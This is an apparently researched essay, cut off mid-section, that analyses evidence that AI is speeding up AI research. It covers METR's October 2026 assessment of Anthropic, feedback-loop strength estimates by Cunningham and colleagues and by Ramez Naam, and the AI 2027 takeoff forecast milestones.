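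What A measures also matters. Models that track efficiency leave out gains in intelligence itself, so progress could be faster than they predict. But some measures could reach infinity without AI becoming very intelligent. METR's time horizon would become infinite if a system stopped making mistakes on the kinds of task METR uses, even if it were still poor at learning new skills or having original ideas.

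## METR's investigation of Anthropic: is AI already speeding up AI progress?

The growth models and Ord's analysis mostly concern a future in which AI does all the research. In 2026 people still ran AI research, with agents doing a growing share of the work, and outsiders had little way of knowing how much the agents had sped up research. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal records for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the difference.

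### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's records

METR's investigation lasted from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, and historical data on the efficiency of its training methods. METR also saw headcounts, code output, spending on agents and the results of staff surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

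Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so the study relies on Anthropic's own scores for them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives details relevant to the study's independence. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

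The result surprised the investigators. METR had reasoned that research gets harder over time and that past progress depended on growing compute, so a marked acceleration would probably require some other input to grow very fast. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### How much faster the scores are rising

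The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* explains that AECI follows Epoch AI's method but adds results from Anthropic's internal benchmarks. METR dated unreleased models from the day most Anthropic employees could use them, which put these models on the same timeline as public ones.

From October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, gives the newer trend as about 29 points a year, which would make the older one about 15.

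The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR's overall judgement of "about twice" is also based on evidence that it could not publish. METR would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3, and its team was not unanimous.

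Three models that Anthropic had not released make a lasting speed-up more likely, because they continue the steeper trend. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that they finished training between July and October 2026. With only the public models, as thezvi points out, someone could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single leap and that progress then continued at its old pace.

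There could have been both a one-time jump and a lasting change in the trend. dprkay redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before, and this matched the points quite well. Allowing ten weeks for researchers to start benefiting from the new model raised the figure to 1.69. Both fits are rough because they rely on a few points with wide error bars, but they show that part of the 1.9 may come from one unusually good model.

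### Why METR gives AI most of the credit

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It had figures for training compute in many parts of the process, and Kaplan's December figures on training compute also support this conclusion. Faster compute growth was the obvious alternative explanation because, if Anthropic had gone from tripling its training compute every year to increasing it tenfold every year, scores could have risen faster without any help from AI.

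This rules out a change in the growth rate of training compute, though, as dprkay observes, it does not obviously rule out a one-time larger increase for a single model. It also provides little evidence about how much compute Anthropic uses for experiments.

METR then had to divide the remaining speed-up between AI and everything else, such as hiring and better methods that people would have found anyway. The interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress, but METR had no experiment in which half the company worked without Claude. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

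METR guesses that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the speedup in AI progress. If progress was twice as fast as before, it would have been about 1.2 times as fast without AI's growing contribution, so AI made it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. METR's range for the total speedup is 1.3 to 3 times. If AI's share was also 80% at those two ends, AI made progress about 1.2 times as fast at the low end and 2.1 times as fast at the high end.

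The timing makes the 80% harder to accept. Scores began rising faster in late 2025, when agents were much weaker, and METR thinks other causes played a large role then. AI could account for most of the speed-up a year later only if those other causes faded and AI replaced them, or if the total kept growing as AI added to it. METR does mention signs that some growth rates rose further in recent months. dprkay guesses that the speed-up was about 1.5 times for much of 2026 and only recently reached 2.

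### What Anthropic removed from the report

METR submitted about a hundred pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the redacted material. Even METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to fit this evidence together, since much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR acknowledged that the public now has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

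Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That is a reasonable concern if the speed-up comes from methods that rivals could copy, but the redactions leave the 80% figure dependent on the judgement of a small team. At the time, Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and its chief executive was calling on the industry to slow down. Evidence of fast progress could help both the share sale and the call for a slowdown.

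An earlier Anthropic disclosure shows that public versions can omit useful details from private ones. According to Brinsa, the public report, published in August, said that AI had sped up research substantially but had not doubled its pace. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2. It considered this more likely to be too high than too low, but still thought it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but called it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

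### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

Anthropic's own productivity figures are much larger than 2.

| Measure | Increase | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times | 2024 |
| Code per engineer, third quarter of 2026 | over 45 times | 2024 |
| Staff's estimates of their own productivity, October 2026 | about 12 times | working without AI |
| Growth of benchmark scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times | the earlier trend |

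The first code figure comes from *When AI builds itself*, in which Anthropic cautions that the figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain because it counts lines of code, not their quality. The second comes from a securities filing that Infobae covered in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). This suggests that engineers increasingly direct and review the code while Claude writes it.

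Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out what the eightfold increase in code implies. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and every experiment needs coding and other work in a fixed ratio, even instant coding could only double the number of experiments, and therefore the amount of code. Since engineers produced eight times as much, they must have changed how they work, perhaps by building three versions of an idea instead of arguing about which one to build. If coding and other work can partly replace each other (an elasticity of substitution of 1) and have equal weight, eight times as much code makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive.

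All of Kwa's models put the gain from coding agents above 2, though others at METR disagree with that conclusion. The models assume that each line of code is as useful and concise as before, but the third-quarter figure suggests otherwise. By the same formula, 45 times as much code would make a researcher 6.7 times as productive, so productivity would have more than doubled in one quarter. Benchmark scores show no jump of that size. The two code counts may not be strictly comparable, but much of the extra code was probably wordier or did little to improve the models. A commenter on Kwa's note described testing more product ideas than before while finding good ones about as often.

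The twelvefold figure comes from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR treats these polls as very loose evidence. The Indian Express reports that the figure was double what staff had said a few months earlier about Claude Mythos 5. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already objected to a staff survey because of its small sample, its framing and the known difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

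People may also mean different things by "twelve times as productive". Someone who uses Claude to build twelve small tools in the time it used to take to build one has produced twelve times as much, but eleven of those tools may not have been worth building by hand. Similarly, the experiments that Anthropic's researchers once skipped were presumably the less promising ones. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety group Redwood Research proposed a stricter meaning for an earlier Anthropic figure of 4. Anthropic would have to value its AI systems as much as having all its technical staff do four hours of work in every hour, on everything from coding to meetings, without any AI. Redwood thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful.

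Even if every researcher really became twelve times as productive, the company's models would not improve twelve times as fast. A researcher can set up an experiment in an afternoon and then wait days for the chips to run it. If researchers and compute have equal weight and are hard to substitute for each other, with an elasticity of 0.5, making researchers twelve times as productive multiplies total research effort by only 1.8. This is close to the speed-up METR measured. But a smaller productivity gain would give the same result if labour could replace compute more easily, so we can't use the match to settle the dispute about how much chips limit research.

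In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If the 26% is a share of working time and Claude did that work instantly, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Most of a doubling in speed would therefore have to come from AI helping people with the other 74%.

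METR's interviews support this. Anthropic staff said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself. But researchers described early signs that such contributions might come soon. In Anthropic's published research experiments, agents did well at problems with a clear score, which suggests that these contributions might appear first on problems of that kind.

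### A late arrival of reasoning models

Anthropic might have sped up for the same reason OpenAI did earlier. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose about 90% faster from April 2024 than before, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. These changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a growing use of reinforcement learning. Agents could do little research then, so hardly anyone credits them with that acceleration.

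nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, points out that the 2024 speed-up was almost entirely OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their progress also became about twice as fast and then stayed roughly steady. If reasoning models caused one doubling and AI assistance caused another, the leading edge of the field should now be moving about four times as fast as it did before 2024. As far as nostalgebraist can tell from noisy data, each company has had a single doubling, at different times. The simplest explanation would be that large-scale reinforcement learning started to pay off later at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

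This explains some of METR's results well. The speed-up falls to 1.4 times when METR includes all developers, as one would expect if Anthropic had been catching up. METR also lists an unusually slow period before the break as one reason it might be overestimating the acceleration. A steeper trend that lasts a year is not by itself a sign of AI assistance, because OpenAI's lasted too. According to dprkay, one Anthropic researcher quoted in the report favoured an explanation that did not involve AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

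The timing does not fit perfectly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which owed much of its improvement to reinforcement learning, came out in February 2025, so Anthropic was already benefiting from such training during the slower period, although it may not yet have been using it on a large scale. The lack of a second doubling at OpenAI is also weaker evidence than it looks, because outsiders see only the models OpenAI releases, whereas the lasting change at Anthropic became visible through unreleased models. OpenAI has reported faster improvement at predicting text in 2026, which it attributes only partly to automation.

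Reasoning models are a good explanation for the start of Anthropic's acceleration, and METR's view of late 2025 is compatible with this explanation. They would also explain much of the pace in October 2026 if their effect persisted, as it did at OpenAI. METR's 80% is justified only if METR had reason to think that this effect had largely worn off or that AI had added a further speed-up. Data on several companies' internal models would help distinguish these possibilities, especially if it showed that companies that adopted reasoning early sped up again as their agents improved.

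### Whether every point is the same size

Gregory Lewis raises the more basic objection that capability scores lack equal units. Nobody has shown that going from 130 to 140 on a capability index is as large an improvement as going from 150 to 160, so it is unclear what "twice as fast" means.

Suppose the longest task an AI system can complete grows from one hour to two in the first year, to four in the second, and to sixteen in the third. Progress measured in doublings was 1, 1 and 2, so it was twice as fast in the third year as in the second. Progress measured in hours was 1, 2 and 12, so it was six times as fast. A third scale could keep the systems in the same order as the other two scales do but give each year's gain the same number of points, and then progress would show no acceleration.

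Benchmark results show which tests each model passes, but converting them into points requires an assumption about how the difficulty of those tests is distributed. METR's estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on that assumption, and at the low end there is hardly any acceleration. Most of the assumptions METR tried fit the results about equally well. dprkay adds that this kind of index may tend to produce straight lines, because people design new benchmarks in response to what models can already do. Near-perfect scores are also becoming more common on Anthropic's benchmarks, which leaves fewer tests that can distinguish the newest models.

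METR's time horizons offer a partial check because they measure tasks by how long skilled people take to do them. The doubling time of these horizons fell from 196 days (about 6.4 months) over the long run to about 3.6 months on the newer, harder tasks, which is 1.8 times as fast. The agreement is encouraging, but the two doubling times come from different sets of tasks and cover several developers, and measuring progress in doublings is itself a choice of scale.

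Both measures also depend on well-specified tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's caution that messier work may not have sped up as much. The shadow evaluations and Epoch AI's own staff tasks suggest that progress on such work could be considerably slower. But METR also notes that AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects, so the error could be in either direction.

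### Limits that METR did not find

METR looked for anything that might stop progress within the next twelve months, including limits on algorithmic progress, data, training compute and compute for experiments. It saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in any of these areas. But its view of particular bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detailed information, and it has little confidence in its current assessment.

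thezvi takes this to mean that nothing observed would prevent further acceleration. The empirical finding is narrower. A shortage of chips for experiments could allow Anthropic to keep improving its models at twice the old rate while preventing it from ever reaching four times that rate, and METR would then be right that nothing had stopped progress. METR does argue separately that the lack of observed bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns creates a significant risk of still faster acceleration. That is a claim about risk, and it falls well short of a forecast that the acceleration will happen or that the loop could sustain itself.

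The four limits also leave out the work that people still do. Anthropic's researchers choose the research directions and make the most important contributions to training. Because its staff already use agents for most of their coding, the company has less to gain from making that coding even faster. Any further doubling would have to come increasingly from work that AI can't yet do alone.

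## The 15 percent threshold: estimates of how strong the loop is now

If a company's models start improving twice as fast, the pace may keep rising or it may settle at the new level. Which happens depends on how much each improvement in AI contributes to the next. In September 2026, nine economists (Cunningham et al.) estimated that contribution from public data. By their rough calculation, the feedback loop has a little over half the strength needed for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps speeding up without the company adding staff or chips.

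### Three elasticities

An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1% and everything else stays the same. If a farmer spreads 1% more fertiliser and harvests 0.3% more wheat, the elasticity of the harvest to fertiliser is 0.3. For larger changes it works as an exponent, so twice as much fertiliser multiplies the harvest by 2^0.3, or about 1.23. Elasticities multiply along a chain of effects, so if a 1% larger harvest cuts the price of bread by 0.5%, 1% more fertiliser cuts the price by 0.15%.

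In AI research the chain closes on itself. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models get more research done, and research produces better algorithms. The strength of the loop is

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency

and progress accelerates by itself if the product is above 1.

The return to research is the ratio r from the growth equation. The response of research effort to capability is how much more research the same staff and chips produce when the models improve. The response of capability to efficiency is how much the models improve when the algorithms become more efficient.

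In the basic model of the software-only loop, each doubling of efficiency doubled the workforce, so the other two terms multiplied to 1 and r alone determined whether the loop accelerated. As long as people do much of the work and experiments need chips, doubling efficiency less than doubles research effort.

### From a threshold of 15% to an estimate of 9%

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They set the return to research at 1 and the response of capability to efficiency at 6.5, so each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points (6.5 × ln 2). The loop then reaches a strength of 1 if every point raises research productivity by about 15% (1/6.5). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

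To see how much a point has really been worth, the economists compared two dates. In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with Claude Code, its coding agent, and nobody had firm evidence that AI made engineers faster at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by 2026 Anthropic's staff were estimating that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that gives

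ln 4 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9% per point

loop strength = 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56

At that strength, doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points and multiplies research effort by about 1.5. But with a return of 1, ideas get harder to find so quickly that effort has to double to maintain the pace, so progress would slow if the company stopped adding staff and chips.

### How firm each number is

In a July 2026 note for METR, two of the nine economists, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. Some of the three inputs are looser than others.

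The figure of 6.5 is the best measured. It is the slope of a line fitted to models' scores and training compute, and it is roughly consistent with past progress. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and efficiency about threefold, which at that slope should have raised scores by about 17 points a year. Before late 2025, Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on the company's own version of the index.

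However, the slope measures the effect of more compute, and Cunningham and colleagues have to assume that better algorithms have the same effect. Some improvements, like the transformer, help mainly in large training runs. In an extreme case the economists describe, once algorithms have outrun the available compute, improving them further achieves nothing and capability stops growing. They also suggest a reason for optimism about the loop, which is that developers may have found mostly large-scale methods because they kept getting more chips. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips would look for methods that suit small runs, as university laboratories already do.

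The return to research is growth in efficiency divided by growth in research effort, as in Ho and Whitfill's estimates. Staff numbers have grown two- to threefold a year and chips about 3.3-fold, so research effort has roughly tripled each year whatever weight each input gets. The economists left out the compute that companies use to run research agents, because no company publishes its cost. That compute may no longer be small, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Counting it would make research effort grow faster and lower the return, unless efficiency growth has also sped up.

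The loop may be stronger now than the 2024 estimate of threefold annual growth in efficiency implies. That estimate covers only pretraining, and a newer one for all of model development is tenfold. If research effort still triples each year, tenfold growth implies a return of about 2.1. Jared Kaplan's remarks on the compute behind Claude models also suggest a higher return.

The weakest input by far is how research effort responds to capability, for which the economists say they have almost no evidence. The fourfold gain is the staff's own estimate, from the document that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are measured to a different model. In its speedrun study, METR cites another survey, of technical workers, with a gain of about 2 and a full range of 1.4 to 2, and notes that both sources come with strong warnings to be cautious. The table shows the strength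 of the loop for different gains and returns.

| Productivity gain over 16 points | Return of 1 | Return of 1.5 | Return of 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 0.84 | 1.18 |

With a return of 1.5, the threshold falls from 15% to about 10% per point, and the 9% estimate falls just short. A return of about 1.8 would be enough to cross it. Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models was 1.9, so anyone who trusts both that figure and Anthropic's staff must conclude that the loop is already self-sustaining.

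But the table equates staff productivity with research productivity. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If staff get a third of the weight and chips the rest, making staff four times as productive raises research effort only 1.6-fold. Each point is then worth about 3%, and the strength of the loop is 0.19 with a return of 1 and 0.39 with a return of 2.1. The economists mention that the gain in research should be smaller than the gain for staff, but they don't adjust the 9% for it, even though this correction matters more than the dispute over the return.

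The 9% is an average, so it could also understate the current gain by just as much. The economists think each point has become more valuable, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the gain per point had risen steadily from zero over those 16 points, it would have ended at about 17%, just above the threshold.

The calculation also omits two other loops. In the first, better models earn more money, which buys more chips. In the second, AI can find ways to run models with less compute, so the same chips support more AI researchers. The second loop could in principle push the total above 1 when the main loop falls short. It looks weak at present, because agents in the NanoGPT speedrun ran out of improvements after spending a few thousand dollars.

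### Naam's lower estimate

In a September 2026 essay, Ramez Naam gave a much lower estimate, a current strength of 0.1 to 0.2, meaning the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He sorts self-improvement into five types. Type 1 is AI that makes human researchers more productive, types 2 to 4 are increasingly autonomous but still face diminishing returns, and type 5 is a runaway loop. Naam expects autonomous self-improvement to arrive eventually but doubts that it would run away without a major conceptual breakthrough.

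Part of Naam's evidence is how little AI does alone. OpenAI's agents succeeded without help at only 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. An Anthropic graph showed Claude collaborating on or leading more than 90% of research and development tasks, but completing none of them autonomously. These are good reasons to think that research without people is some way off. They are weaker evidence about the strength of the loop, because acceleration can sustain itself while a company keeps its researchers, as long as it no longer needs more of them.

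If the return to research is 1 and the response of capability is 6.5, as the economists assume, Naam's range means that a point on the index adds 1.5–3% to research productivity, not 9%. Two different calculations from published figures also give values that low for this disputed number.

One estimate starts from a comparison in Naam's October sequel, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens per researcher as before, but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. The elasticity of experiments to tokens is then ln 1.6 / ln 124, or about 0.1. At that rate, doubling the number of experiments would take over a thousand times as many tokens. If doubling efficiency only lets agents write twice as many tokens, the strength of the loop is 0.1 with a return of 1, and 0.2 with a return of 2.

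The other calculation uses Cunningham and colleagues' own formula. They cite research which implies that one more point on the index has about the same effect as running 15–30% more AI researchers. The formula uses AI researchers' share of research spending to estimate how much this adds to research. If running them takes a tenth of the budget, each point adds 1.5–3%. The share would have to be at least half for each point to add 15%, the threshold.

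The two estimates disagree about how much a better model adds to research because they rely on different evidence. The 9% figure depends on staff's reports of their own productivity, which are probably too generous. Counting experiments is too strict, since a better model may help researchers choose better experiments, and a shortage of chips can limit the number of experiments however good the models are. With the correction for the cost of staff, the economists' own method gives 0.19, which is within Naam's range. The gap between the published estimates therefore comes more from one generous assumption than from a conflict between two theories.

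They disagree more about what happens next. Cunningham and colleagues expect the loop to strengthen as models improve and say it could soon become self-sustaining. Naam expects diminishing returns to weaken it at every step. He objects to the assumption in Forethought's example that doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the number of papers, and to the even larger effect that Chan and colleagues assume. In the experiments he reviews, each tenfold increase in the number of agents improves performance on hard problems by roughly the same small amount, or by less each time. Such returns could not sustain a loop in which every doubling of efficiency requires a fixed percentage more research.

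This is a strong objection to relying on the number of agents alone. It is weaker against a loop in which the agents also become more capable, which is the effect the 15% threshold measures. If a team of agents is limited because they all think of the same few ideas, adding another thousand copies would not help, but a better model might think of different ones.

### What the doubled pace adds

METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast came after both estimates. It doesn't show that the loop has crossed the threshold, because a weaker loop can also raise the pace as long as the numbers of staff and chips keep growing.

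Suppose that growth in staff and chips would by itself raise scores by 10 points a year, and that the loop has a strength of 0.5. Those 10 points increase research effort enough to add another 5, the 5 add 2.5, and so on, for a total of 20. In general, once the feedback has had time to build up, it multiplies the pace by

1 / (1 − loop strength)

A loop at or above 1 has no such total, because each round adds at least as much as the one before. The formula gives these results:

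| Loop strength | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace compared with no feedback | 1.1 times | 1.25 times | 1.7 times | 2.3 times | 5 times |

METR's guess about AI's share of the speed-up implies that AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which corresponds to a loop strength of 0.4. METR's range for this factor is 1.2 to 2.1, which gives strengths from 0.17 to 0.52. The central figure is closer to the economists' 0.56 than to Naam's estimate, although the low end of the range would fit his. Feedback takes time to build up, so if AI had this much effect within about a year, the loop may be somewhat stronger than 0.4.

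The result is a bigger problem for another of Naam's arguments. Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, on Noahpinion, lists the absence of any acceleration in AI progress among Naam's original reasons for doubt. Progress has now accelerated, at least at Anthropic, but the cause is still in dispute. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* mentions sceptics who think Anthropic's progress reflects spending on compute that is growing even faster. METR ruled this out for training compute but not for compute used in experiments. If extra chips for experiments explain part of the speed-up, their effect should be counted in the 10 points that the company would have gained anyway, and the loop is weaker than METR's guess implies.

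There is also no clear sign that the loop has strengthened since the economists made their estimate. Anthropic's staff put their productivity gain at about 4 times in the spring of 2026 and about 12 times in October. The company's scores were rising by about 29 points a year, so they rose roughly 14 points while the reported gain tripled. That is an increase of about 8% per point, almost the same as before. The loop may still have strengthened, but a large jump in reported productivity is not enough to show that it has.

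### Acceleration in checkable work only

All these calculations use one number for capability, but Cunningham and colleagues also consider a model with two. Narrow capability is what an AI system needs to improve algorithms, and broad capability is what makes it useful in the rest of the economy. Only narrow capability feeds back into research, so algorithms could improve faster and faster while most other skills did not.

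For instance, even if efficiency starts growing 1.5 times as fast, a model's skill at negotiating contracts will improve at only three-quarters of its old pace if each doubling of efficiency now adds half as much to that skill. The economists think such a slowdown in some skills is more likely in the near term than an acceleration in all of them. They expect the fastest progress in software, mathematics, games and other work that is easy to check reliably, and slower progress where success is hard to define.

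Naam similarly expects superhuman AI in domains where machines can generate unlimited practice and check it almost perfectly. OpenAI's solution of the famous Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics shows how capable AI can become in such domains. But Naam points out that the strongest models still need far more training data than people do and struggle to learn reliably from experience.

It is less clear whether AI research is one of the checkable domains. Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes, argues that it is, because a lot of progress comes from persistence and from connecting ideas in neighbouring areas, and experiments show what works. This fairly describes much of the work, and it would let the loop run on the skills that AI acquires most easily. However, it is easier to test whether one setting beats another than whether a question is worth asking, and in the shadow evaluations agents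 ran hundreds of experiments without producing a finding that experts valued.

In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson compares a narrow acceleration to a country that trains its people mainly in mathematics and tries to get rich by selling mathematical advice. World demand for such advice is small, and mathematical skill carries over too little into other professions. Hanson adds that if AI had made programmers much more productive, their total pay should have risen, but it has not noticeably done so. The comparison is more convincing than the evidence from pay, because total pay could also stay flat if AI were replacing programmers as fast as it created demand for software.

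Narrow progress could still turn into broad progress. A system that only optimises algorithms might find a method that learns from far fewer examples, or one that lets a model keep learning while people use it. Either would help with work that can't be checked automatically. The calibration can't show how likely this is. The economists guess that efficiency will continue to improve capability at the same rate, because benchmark scores have risen by nearly the same amount each time compute grew by a given factor. But benchmarks favour tasks that someone can mark.

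### Growth spurts

A loop that crosses the threshold may not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of model training than others, and show how this could produce a spurt of growth that then fades.

Say that training a model involves two processes that each cost 50 units of compute, and that AI knows how to improve only one of them. Each time AI halves the cost of that process, the total falls:

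| Halvings | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 100 | 75 | 62.5 | 56.3 | 53.1 |
| Gain in overall efficiency | | 33% | 20% | 11% | 6% |

The algorithm that AI is working on gets twice as good every time, but overall efficiency can never exceed twice its starting level. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to training costs instead of research time. Progress picks up again only if AI learns to improve the other process too.

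An algorithm can also be close to its limit from the start. If the program that runs a calculation on a chip already reaches half the chip's maximum speed, nobody can make it more than twice as fast. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may still be able to improve a lot.

The economists expect AI to help most where checking results takes little compute, such as making models cheaper to run, and least where it takes a lot, such as designing a new architecture whose benefits can be confirmed only in a large training run. They recommend recording which kinds of algorithm AI has improved most. If most of Anthropic's recent gains came from work with limited room for further improvement, the company could measure a loop strength above 1 for a generation or two of models and then see it fall, without any change in its staff, chips or policies.

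## AI 2027 and later forecasts: how soon and how fast

A forecast of a rapid takeoff needs two estimates: when AI systems will be able to take over AI research, and how fast progress will go afterwards. The best-known forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a scenario in which the AI of a fictional company, OpenBrain, becomes a superhuman programmer in March 2027. In one of the two endings, the company races ahead and has superintelligence by December. In the other, it slows down. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year when they published the scenario in April 2025, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. A forecaster's median can be much later than their most likely year if they think long delays are possible.

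### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, divide the takeoff into four milestones:

- A superhuman coder does all the coding in AI research at the level of the company's best engineer, but 30 times as fast. With 5% of its computing power, the company can run 30 copies for every human researcher.
- A superhuman AI researcher has the same speed and numbers, and matches the best human researcher at everything, including the choice of experiments.
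- A superintelligent AI researcher is twice as far above the company's best researcher as that person is above the median one, on a logarithmic scale.
- A superintelligence has a similar lead over the best people in every kind of mental work.

The superhuman coder has roughly closed the agency gap for software, since it can complete any programming project while people decide which experiments to run. The next step is to close the gap in research judgement. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that both gaps would close together, perhaps because great engineers and great scientists have the same agency and differ only in what they know and understand.

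AI 2027 estimated how long each step between milestones would take people without AI, given the same staff and chips, and how many times faster AI would make software research at each milestone. A simulation then used these speedups to convert the human-only times into calendar time.

| Milestone | Speed-up of software research | Human time to the next milestone | Calendar time to the next | Median date |
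|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 times | 4 years | 4 months | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 times | 19 years | 4 months | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 times | 95 years | 2 months | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 times | | | April 2028 |

The speed-up rises gradually between milestones. If it grows by the same factor with each equal share of the human work, the calendar time is

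time = T × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

where T is the human time and a and b are the speed-ups at the start and end of the step. For the second step, that gives 19 × (1/25 − 1/250) / ln 10, or 0.3 years. The three steps together take a little under a year by this method, and the simulation's median for the whole takeoff is about a year, because one very slow step makes the whole run slow.

The speed-up estimates mostly combine smaller guesses. A superhuman coder might make coding 100 times as fast, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments and think about the results. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how much a company would gain by concentrating its chips on the most important project (1.5 to 3 times), running smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), wasting fewer of them (1.2 to 2) and making them more informative (1.1 to 1.5). They included a discount because copies of one AI share the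 same blind spots. The product was 5.8, and they settled on 5.

The same method gave 417 for the superhuman AI researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought this was too high and chose 25, relying on two estimates from small surveys. One drew on a poll in which six AI safety researchers said how much slower they would work with a tenth of their chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland were open about all this, but a method that overshoots their own estimate 17-fold at the second milestone is weak support for the figure at the first.

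The estimates of how long each step would take human researchers affect the answer even more. The 19-year estimate assumes that automating a median researcher takes the equivalent of ten years of research and that matching the best one takes five more, so total research grows 1.5-fold. The next milestone is twice as far away on a logarithmic scale, so total research has to grow by another 1.5², from 15 years to almost 34, which adds about 19. If matching the best researcher took ten years instead of five, the same calculation would give 60 years. For the last step, the 80% range runs from 2.4 years to a million. The one-year takeoff is therefore the middle of a wide range, in which superintelligence arrives anywhere from June 2027 to after 2100.

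The last step also takes only two months, which is shorter than many training runs. The original calculation set no minimum generation time (the time one turn of the loop takes). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) later added the time needed to retrain models, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

### How time horizons start the clock

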